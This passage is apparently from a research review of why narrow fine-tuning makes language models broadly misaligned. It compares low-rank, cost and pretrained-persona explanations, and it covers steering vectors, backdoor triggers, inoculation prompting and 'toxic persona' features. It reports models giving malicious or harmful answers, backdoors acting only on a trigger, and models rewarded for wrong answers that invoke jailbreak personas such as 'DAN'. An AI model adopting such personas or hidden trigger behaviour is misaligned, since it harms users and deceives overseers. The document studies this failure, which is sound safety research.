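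The researchers suggest that the model already represents general concepts such as caution, and that many of its circuits use these representations. Pushing the model towards such a concept lowers the training loss, but also changes behaviour wherever else the concept matters. This is very close to Cundy's hypothesis, with caution in place of malice. However, the adapters had rank 64, so each could have written along 64 directions in its layer, but used roughly one. The limit on rank can't have forced this, so if low-rank bias explains it, the bias must come from gradient descent itself.

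The trained vectors were also less constant than their name suggests. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added them only at the tokens of the code name, so the experimental setup determined when they were applied.

In the backdoor task, by contrast, they added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still made risky choices only when the trigger was present, with accuracy close to 100% on new examples. The likely explanation involves attention, in which each token takes in information from earlier tokens, taking most from those whose key vectors best match its query vector. The steering vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the key at the trigger, where the stored information happens to favour risky choices. When the researchers restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger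 stopped working. Adding one fixed vector therefore need not change behaviour on every topic, because later layers can make its effect depend on the text.

Other results fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning strengthens one existing concept. Vectors trained on the same function from different random starts had low cosine similarity with each other. They also had very low similarity with the obvious candidate for the concept's vector, which is the model's average activation on the real concept, such as "divide by four", minus its activation on the code name. *Interim Research Report* (Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2025), an earlier study of the risk task, compared a trained safety vector with one taken from a LoRA adapter. Their cosine similarity was about 0.5, so projecting one onto the other keeps only a quarter of its squared length. Different vectors might still act through the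 same concept if later layers respond to only part of each, but then a vector's direction would be weak evidence of which concept it strengthens.

On the backdoor test, models that had learned the conditional behaviour almost perfectly were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a backdoor. This happened with both LoRA and steering vectors, so restricting training even to a single vector does not guarantee that what the model learns will generalise beyond the trained behaviour.

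### Steering vectors for emergent misalignment

None of those tasks involved broad misalignment. Pepe and Tipirneni (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, applied the same approach to insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with LoRA on one layer at a time. Training layer 21 or 41 had a large effect, layer 31 a moderate one, and layer 51 almost none. They then averaged the shifts that each adapter produced on unrelated text and added the average to the original model.

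The steered models gave misaligned answers resembling those of the fine-tuned models, but the vectors had to be 150, 35 and 20 times their natural size in layers 21, 31 and 41 respectively. If the adapters had only added these vectors, their natural size would have been enough. The steered models were also less coherent than the fine-tuned ones at the same level of misalignment. The layer-51 adapter produced very consistent shifts from token to token, but its vector caused no apparent misalignment, so a consistent shift does not always push the model towards malice.

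Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained steering vectors to make Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct continue an ordinary web server program with harmful code. He trained one vector for each of four kinds of harmful code, using a single example each time. He then added each vector along with another that suppressed refusals. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector. It never did so without steering or with only the refusal-suppressing vector.

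A member of the team behind the original insecure-code experiment asked Dunefsky how one example could be enough to train a steering vector when fine-tuning had needed a diverse dataset. The two largely agreed that fine-tuning can memorise a few examples, whereas a single vector lacks the capacity to do so and has to encode something general. This is the constraint hypothesis in its clearest form. Dunefsky added that his training objective might also have discouraged memorising, because it aimed for a moderate probability of the harmful code rather than the highest possible one. At higher steering strengths, the answers changed from general malice to code and talk of hacking, so the vector also carried information about the specific task.

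### Two routes to broad misalignment

A limit on rank can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also causes broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore propose two routes.

The recruitment route applies to covert data such as insecure code. A low-rank adapter can't easily build a dedicated circuit for writing insecure code, so training strengthens, or "recruits", the existing persona, which also produces some insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the circuit, so it can fit the data without strengthening the persona. The direct route applies to overt data such as bad medical advice. The weights that fit this data are close to weights that cause broad misalignment, so training leads to broad misalignment at any capacity.

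Some of the evidence for recruitment comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who shifted the activations of the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B along the persona direction before fine-tuning and measured the loss on insecure code. The slope was −0.52, meaning that movement towards the persona reduced the loss, while a random direction gave a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning the slope was about −0.004, so the persona no longer helped. But before fine-tuning the slope on secure code was −0.37, and training on secure code doesn't make the model misaligned. Much of the initial benefit therefore seems to have little to do with the code being insecure.

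The training losses also raise doubts about whether the adapter lacks capacity. With the same training software, rank-32 LoRA ended at a loss of 0.16 to 0.17 and full fine-tuning at 0.20 to 0.22, so LoRA fitted the training data better. Within LoRA, Drake and Eberstadt use "capacity" to mean a combination of rank and how far training has gone, which makes the claim harder to test by changing the rank alone.

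They also ruled out two simpler explanations of why full fine-tuning spreads some behaviours and not others. The first is that full fine-tuning avoids the persona on insecure code only because its update is so large. When they penalised large updates, the model stopped writing insecure code, but the misalignment rate stayed at about 1% or less. The rates in the table contradict the second explanation, that more openly harmful data produce more misalignment. These rates are shares of all answers to the eight questions, averaged over the base and instruct models.

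| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misalignment rate after full fine-tuning | Size of loss slope after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

In the two-route account, the outcome depends on capacity and on the distance between the solution to the training task and broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt say that they propose this distance but have not measured it well, since their geometric measure barely separates medical advice from code. They rely instead on the loss slope, which puts the four datasets in the right order, but a random ordering of four items would be right one time in 24. The slopes also come from models that had finished training, so a large slope could be a result of broad misalignment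 rather than its cause.

The account correctly predicted that bad medical advice would cause broad misalignment under LoRA. The misaligned share of all answers was 25.1% in the instruct model and 28.5% in the base model. This was a safe prediction, because other researchers had already produced the effect by training low-rank adapters on such advice. GPT-4o is a harder case. Fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign it, but OpenAI has not disclosed the fine-tuning method. Even if that method changes all the weights, the account's defenders could still explain the result by saying that insecure code is closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, so the GPT-4o result can't count against the account.

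### A rank-one update can be narrow

Low rank does not imply that an update acts broadly, though the constraint argument depends on that assumption. A rank-one update σuvᵀ always changes the output along u, but the size of the change is proportional to v·x, the input's component along v.

Suppose an input has two components, one that is the same for all text and one that is present only in code, so code tokens are (1, 1) and all other tokens are (1, 0). If v = (1, 0), the update adds the same vector everywhere, like a steering vector. If v = (0, 1), it adds that vector to code and nothing to other text. Both updates have rank one and the same singular value. To explain broad misalignment, the persona view therefore also needs a reason why training finds a v that makes the update affect all text.

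Trained adapters can respond to specific content. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter on each of the 448 attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions written by a reasoning model. On three benchmarks, the adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. One adapter responded mainly to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. These examples are hand-picked, but a language model judged that 22% of the adapters responded to one clear thing. The adapters in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) are even more selective. Each has one read vector and one write vector, in a single matrix, and acts when a particular trigger appears, such as a common word or a numerical code.

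v may be broad because nothing in narrow training data pushes gradient descent towards a selective one. If g is the gradient of the loss at a layer's output, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weight matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, so the update responds to any input that resembles the training input x. Suppose code tokens are (3, 1) and other tokens are (3, 0), where the first component is shared by all tokens and the second is specific to code. After a step on code alone, v points along (3, 1), and the response is proportional to 10 on code and 9 on everything else. The same happens in full fine-tuning and in LoRA, whose matrix A also changes along x, so the breadth in this example does not come from a limit on rank. Adding ordinary text on which the output must stay the same would push v towards (0, 1), and a rank-one update would still be enough.

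Real models show a similar pattern. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and often found a constant shift. They attribute this shift to a concept that all the training examples share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

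The shift reflected the topic of the training data as well as a persona. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens closest to the shift included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added more of the shift and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

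## The view that the broad solution wins because it costs less

A selective update may also be harder to reach than a broad one, as Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A broad solution gives bad answers on every topic, while a narrow solution gives them only on the training topic. Both fit the training data, but according to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues hold that the broad solution has lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model handles pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues describe the same argument in terms of efficiency and stability. A solution is usually called efficient if a small change to the weights reaches a given loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are disturbed a little.

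Efficiency depends on the size of the update, and multiplying a matrix by ten makes it ten times larger without changing its rank. Stability depends on how steeply the loss rises around the solution, which is also distinct from rank. If this view is right, gradient descent could favour broad misalignment even without a bias towards low rank.

### An illustration with rank-one updates

The following illustration is invented and far simpler than a language model. Suppose that the activation for every prompt is a vector of length one,

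h = √0.8 m + √0.2 g

where m is a unit vector shared by all topics and g is a unit vector specific to one topic. All these unit vectors are perpendicular to one another. Fine-tuning adds a rank-one update uvᵀ, where u has length one and stands for bad behaviour. The training data require an output of 1 along u on the trained topic, so the read vector v must satisfy v·h = 1.

The smallest v that does this is h itself, with a squared length of 1. It gives an output of 0.8 on any other topic, because prompts on two different topics share only their m components. A fully narrow solution must give no weight to m, so all of its output comes from g. Because g is a weak component of the prompt, v has to be g/√0.2, with a squared length of 5.

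Both updates have rank one, so a preference for low rank can't distinguish between them, but a preference for small updates favours the broad one. Minimising the nuclear norm also favours the broad update, because the nuclear norm of a rank-one matrix is its only nonzero singular value, which is 1 for the broad update and about 2.24 for the narrow one. Plain gradient descent reaches the broad update without any penalty on size. If v starts at zero, every step adds a multiple of h, so training ends at v = h.

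The two solutions fit the data equally well, but the broad one has the lower loss when both are limited to the same update size. For example, if the squared length of v cannot exceed 1, the broad solution still reaches the required output of 1, while the narrow one reaches only 0.45.

Adding training examples from other topics changes which solution is smallest. The table shows the smallest v when the training data also require an output of zero on some other topics.

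| Other topics in the training data | Squared length of the smallest v | Output on a topic not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.78 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 4.51 | 0.10 |

Every update in the table has rank one. As the number of topics grows, the smallest solution approaches the fully narrow one.

### Overlap between topics

The 0.8 in the illustration stands for the overlap between topics, and greater overlap makes the bad behaviour spread further. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for this pattern in six open models. They used 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chosen because a model told to be evil had answered each one harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training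 data drew more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

These correlations come from whichever layer gave the best result. Distance may also partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is, because for the medical, financial and sports data the more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training examples. Open-endedness doesn't explain the pattern for insecure code.

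The same researchers also changed the overlap by rewriting training data in another format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into functions that return the advice. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% when they trained on the code versions instead of the same content as ordinary advice. This fits the illustration, since the evaluation questions look more like requests for advice than like coding tasks.

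Zhang and colleagues also found that the more an evaluation prompt overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the activations of the two. At layer 32 of their 64-layer models, a curve based on this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, against 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

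Mixing in harmless examples tests the other part of the illustration. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it gave some when the researchers set the questions at sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

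Adding a small amount of harmless data can narrow the misalignment without removing it. After fine-tuning on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the questions included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made them more like the training data.

These results support the idea that overlap determines how far the behaviour spreads. They are weaker evidence about why training uses the overlap, because a persona that the model adopts more readily in familiar contexts could produce the same pattern.

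### Does lower loss bring more misalignment?

If the broad solution has lower loss, it should be hard to find a training run that reaches the same loss and stays better aligned. Zhang and colleagues searched for one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA and varying how the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, changed during training. The learning rate fell smoothly in some runs, sometimes with restarts, and repeatedly rose and fell in others. They then looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in score within those pairs.

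The largest gap was about 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions from the original work, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. The gap generally shrank as the number of questions grew, so the larger one was probably noise. Misalignment also increased as training loss fell, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

This shows that the broad solution is easy to reach, but not that the narrow one has a higher loss, because none of the runs produced a narrow solution to compare it with. The schedules may have been too similar to produce one. The runs' loss curves ended close together, and Zhang and colleagues accept that all the runs may have reached the same minimum.

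When models are fine-tuned on insecure code, lower loss doesn't always go with more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained six LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at two ranks and three learning rates, so the adapters differed in more than their loss. The adapter with the highest loss, 0.254, had learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers. Misalignment peaked at 10.4% of all answers to the eight questions, at a loss of 0.198. The adapter with the lowest loss, 0.142, gave misaligned answers 0.6% of the time.

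The order in which models learn also fits the cost view poorly. In the illustration, the output on other topics is 0.8 times the output on the trained topic at every step, so the two grow together. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved checkpoints while training 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a model trained on secure code. Seven runs, from five of the models, became broadly misaligned. On average, these runs had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40.

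Three possibilities would reconcile this with the cost view. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a statistically significant drop in alignment, so they could have missed a small early one. A shift in the activations may also have little effect on sampled answers until it is large enough to change which answer is most probable. Finally, the model may learn most of the task through narrow features, and a change of persona may then reduce the remaining loss. In that case, the broad solution would be an efficient way to finish learning the task, but not to learn most of it.

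There is some evidence that the pressure towards broad misalignment continues late in training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in a set of internal features linked to misalignment. This works well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returns with further training, even though the penalty is still in place. Training seems to produce the same behaviour in another way. One would expect this if broad misalignment kept reducing the loss, although the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

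### The loss slope along the persona direction

Before fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt measured loss slopes of −0.52 on insecure code and −0.37 on secure code, which give an idea of that saving. If the secure-code slope measures the benefit that any code data would produce, only about 0.15 of the 0.52 is specific to insecure code.

Nadaf also found that much of the initial pull towards misalignment has little to do with bad data. He calculated the first training step on several datasets and measured how much each step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Every dataset would raise it, including harmless chat, which had a slightly larger effect than insecure code for a step of the same length. When he compared the same insecure code with and without an educational reason, the version without a reason had a larger effect, but the difference was only about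 7% of the effect the two shared.

The slope of the loss at the start of training also can't show which finished solution costs least. In the illustration, the loss at first falls twice as fast along m as along g, because the prompt's component along m is twice as long. Yet the narrow solution uses only g and fits the data perfectly. A steep initial slope explains why training first moves in a shared direction, but whether it keeps moving that way depends on what else can reduce the loss.

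After full fine-tuning, the four training sets rank in the same order by slope size as by misalignment rate, with insecure code close to zero, but this ranking may not carry over to smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, yet the slope was only 0.013. Drake and Eberstadt warn against comparing slopes across model sizes, because the persona directions lie in different spaces. Even so, a slope close to zero is not enough to conclude that a model is safe.

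### Inoculation

If the persona spreads because it reduces the training loss, removing that benefit should prevent the spread. Inoculation prompting, a method from Tan and colleagues (2025), is meant to do this by adding text to the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem reasonable. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise requested by the user. An ordinary helpful assistant would then write the same code, so a malicious persona should no longer make that code more probable.

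Inoculation reduced the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained with LoRA, from 4.75% to 0.0% of all answers to the eight questions. Two more training runs with inoculation also gave no misaligned answers in 800, compared with 5.1% and 5.5% without it. In the base model, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.0%. Movement along the persona direction also fell nearly to zero, as the explanation predicts. Measuring the loss slope with the added text in place would test the explanation more directly.

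The insecure share of the inoculated model's coherent code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, when the evaluation prompts left out the added text. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the trained behaviour being weaker, or now depending on the added text.

The illustration shows how that dependence could arise. Suppose the text added to excuse the bad behaviour contributes a new component f to every training prompt, with length one and perpendicular to everything else. The smallest read vector is then (h + f)/2. Without the added text, the output falls to 0.5 on the trained topic and 0.4 on other topics. With the added text, the output on other topics is 0.9, higher than the original 0.8.

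Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. Across three datasets, inoculation prevented misalignment on standard questions, but the inoculation prompt could bring it back, as could harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which seemed safe in the original experiment, was also misaligned when the evaluation prompts resembled the training prompts. A model can therefore have a misalignment rate of 0.0% on the eight standard questions and still be broadly misaligned in other contexts.

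The meaning of the added text also matters, but the simple geometry leaves it out. In the illustration, meaningless text would work just as well if it contributed a component of the same length. Nadaf compared an inoculation prompt with a scrambled version of the same length. The real prompt reduced the first training step's push towards misalignment, and the scrambled one had only about a tenth of that effect. He did not train these models to the end, so the result does not show whether their final behaviour would differ.

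### Why would the broad solution be cheap?

One objection is that this view doesn't explain why a small change to the weights can make a real model's answers worse on every topic at once. In the illustration, the broad solution needs only a small change to the weights because the overlap between topics is assumed to be 0.8.

Nadaf looked in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a flat direction, along which the persona can change with almost no effect on the model's existing behaviour, and found none. Such a direction would have been the simplest explanation for the broad solution's advantage. The loss he used to measure behaviour rose more steeply along the persona directions in the weights than along random ones, with about 6.9 times the total curvature. This does not contradict the claim that the broad solution is stable, which concerns the loss around the fine-tuned model. But any advantage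 must come from how much the persona helps with the training data, because changing the persona also disturbs existing behaviour.

Another explanation is that learning insecure code and learning to give harmful answers require similar changes to the weights. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, the gradient of a randomly chosen insecure example was closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure example 86.5% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and the figure for a Qwen model was 60.4%. Since both models were already misaligned, their earlier training may have created some of this similarity.

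Nadaf suggests that the persona structure he found before fine-tuning supplies the missing mechanism, which raises the question of whether pretraining put it there. The cost view would then depend on the pretraining view to explain how one change, to a shared persona, could affect many topics. But it would still explain why training makes that change when a narrower one would also fit the data.

The cost view has most trouble explaining why full fine-tuning on insecure code hardly misaligns Qwen2.5-32B. The illustration does not depend on LoRA, since gradient descent on the whole matrix would reach the same broad solution, as would training with a penalty on the size of the update. But when Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty, the model still did not become broadly misaligned. If their recruitment route is right, the cost of a solution depends on the method as well as on the model and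 the data, and a limit on rank could matter by raising the cost of the narrow solution.

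## The view that the breadth is already in the pretrained model

The pretraining view offers an explanation, missing from the cost view, of why one small change can worsen a model's answers on every topic. To predict text by millions of people, a model has to represent what sort of person is writing, since a writer who is cruel in one paragraph will probably be cruel in the next. If the model stores this in a few representations of character and uses them on every topic, then any training that changes them will change behaviour broadly. In the strong form of this view, the learning rule is almost irrelevant. Training would generalise broadly with or without a bias towards low rank, because pretraining has already linked the behaviours.

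### Two accounts of how the behaviour spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of fine-tuning. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about who is speaking. Bad answers on one topic make a bad character more probable, and the model then answers everything as that character would. On the accumulation account, the broad change in behaviour is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions also govern unrelated behaviour.

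Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, give the fullest statement of the inference account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so one can predict the effect of the training by asking what sort of character that is.

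As an invented example, suppose a model assigns a probability to each of three possible characters for the Assistant: a careful programmer, a careless one who means no harm, and a malicious one. The careful programmer writes insecure code without a warning 5% of the time, and the other two do so 80% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that this character would have written the code, then rescales the results to add up to one.

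| Insecure examples seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 67.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 89.0% | 8.9% |

Three examples make the malicious character 89 times as probable, but more examples could never raise its probability above one in eleven, because a careless character would write insecure code just as often. How far the bad behaviour spreads therefore depends on which characters pretraining made probable. A narrow solution, such as a character who is malicious about code and kind about everything else, would fit the data just as well, but few such people appear in ordinary text.

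If the user asks for vulnerable code to teach a security course, all three characters are equally likely to write it, so the percentages don't change. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way. They also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown this. This result is hard to explain with the accumulation account, because the training never rewarded a German answer.

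Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation closer to accumulation, based on the geometry of features. A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. If training adds an amount α along one feature's direction, the activations also move by α cos θ along any other feature at angle θ to it. When cos θ is 0.3, the movement along the second feature is 30% as large as along the first. According to the summary of this work in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning data whose features lie close to toxic ones are more likely to cause emergent misalignment.

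Nadaf treats the existence of a link before training as one of the points that separate the two accounts. This is a poor test, because the feature-geometry explanation also relies on angles between features that exist before fine-tuning, and it does not require the model to infer who is speaking.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the representations that change when GPT-4o becomes misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a latent or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Their dictionary had 2.1 million latents. They trained the autoencoder on middle-layer activations recorded while the model processed pretraining data, because they expected the relevant representations to have formed during pretraining.

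They then ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. A rise in activation could be a side effect, so they also tested each latent by steering, adding its direction to the original model to see whether misalignment appeared and later subtracting it from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away. They tuned the steering strength for the most promising latents, allowing no more than 10% of answers to be incoherent, and were left with ten latents.

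The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was tenth in the original ranking. The pretraining documents that activate it most are mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role also activate it. Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones across the fine-tuning topics in the study.

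Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The toxic-persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which a sarcasm latent did increase. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, and none matched the pattern of behaviour any single latent produced. It is therefore more accurate to speak of a few representations of character than of one evil persona.

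Fine-tuning also weakens some features. A follow-up post from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent that fell most is active on explanatory web text and on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. But weakening such latents in the original model often caused little misalignment. Losing the assistant persona therefore seems to allow bad behaviour more than cause it.

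### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning might give a misleading picture of how much of the breadth comes from the pretrained model. Another language model, instructed to give bad answers, usually writes the training data, and thousands of its answers might carry over many details of its character. Reinforcement learning transmits much less information, because the model being trained writes its own answers and receives only a number for each.

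Wang and colleagues applied this to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used four topics (code, health, law and car maintenance), and graders rewarded incorrect answers in some runs and correct ones in others. Rewarding incorrect answers led to significant misalignment in many of these settings. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on a representation already in the model.

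With reinforcement learning, the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. But with supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o became about equally misaligned with or without earlier safety training. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. That would make sense if reinforcement learning can only strengthen a character the model already shows occasionally.

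In its written reasoning, one model rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy" persona, and others mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned alternative personas on many more prompts than those rewarded for correct advice. This fits the inference account well, although naming a persona doesn't prove that the persona caused the answer.

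The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.5%. This quick recovery suggests that the assistant persona was still in the weights. But the narrow habit partly remained, since the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

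### Did pretraining put the features there?

A dictionary trained on pretraining data can show that a feature responds to such data, but not when the feature formed. Nadaf's persona subspace has the same limitation. He extracted it from an instruct model, and it overlaps with the direction that represents the assistant (average cosine 0.565), so post-training may have created or sharpened the subspace.

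In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed persona directions through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished instruct models, though they kept changing throughout. At least in this model, post-training did not have to create them.

Vetter and colleagues asked which documents such features correspond to. They fine-tuned four open models on medical, legal and security answers. Some runs used harmful answers and others used sound ones, so that changes due only to the topic would cancel out. They took the features that rose or fell most under harmful training, chose around 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, and steered with each.

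About a fifth of these features could each misalign a model alone. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant produced misaligned answers 62% of the time on the eight standard questions, while the highest rate from fine-tuning the same model was 35%. Steering also produced higher rates than fine-tuning in Gemma 2 and Llama, but not in Qwen, where steering reached 16% and fine-tuning 25%. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment.

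These rates show that a single existing direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning causes it through the same direction. The amount by which fine-tuning had raised a feature did not predict how strongly that feature could misalign the model.

Vetter and colleagues then ran the models on a million web documents to find the ones that activated each effective feature most. The documents came from an open collection of text similar to the original pretraining data, which are not public. The top documents often involved villains, domination or harm presented as justified, while those for the sarcasm features shared a mocking tone across many topics.

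If such documents had created the features, training on them again might bring back the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues turned the human-written documents into pairs of prompts and answers, but these never caused misalignment without also making many answers incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misalignment with under 10% of its answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0%, so both the content of the documents and the form of the training pairs mattered.

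The researchers couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text mattered. A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests it was the format. They trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and the most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment. The most up-voted answers also caused some, so not all of the effect came from the answers being bad.

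Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. A model learns about villains from stories, but bad answers in the assistant's turn teach it that the assistant is a villain. This would explain why a few thousand bad answers can produce a villainous assistant when pretraining on many stories about villains doesn't do so by itself.

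Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Pretraining text can therefore shape the assistant's character, but a better starting character does not necessarily mean that the effects of narrow fine-tuning will spread less.

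### Predicting the spread before fine-tuning

If the links between behaviours exist before fine-tuning, it should be possible to predict where misalignment will appear. In the strongest result of this kind, Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. They measured distance in what they call "base models", but most of these had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training created the geometry.

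Zhang and colleagues used activations from the pretrained model and from the instruct model to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They projected each evaluation prompt's activation onto 150 random directions and used the squared lengths of the projections as predictors. On questions held back from the fit, the predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness with either model's activations. Much of the predictive information therefore seems to be present before post-training.

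The pretrained model's own behaviour was a weaker predictor. Its harmlessness scores on individual questions had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned models, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Different training sets also produced different scores on the same question. Zhang and colleagues point out that these scores would be nearly the same if the pretrained model alone determined them.

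Distance also has limits as a predictor. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changes their meaning. The harmfulness of the answers still varied widely, and distance hardly predicted it, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. However, finding that direction requires fine-tuning the model first, so this method can't make predictions from the original model alone.

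Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a general evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. Over 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. But the instructed models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in OLMo and +0.69 in Gemma, so distance was strongly related to harmfulness in both, but in opposite directions. The comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not against one that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data.

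### Does the model infer a character?

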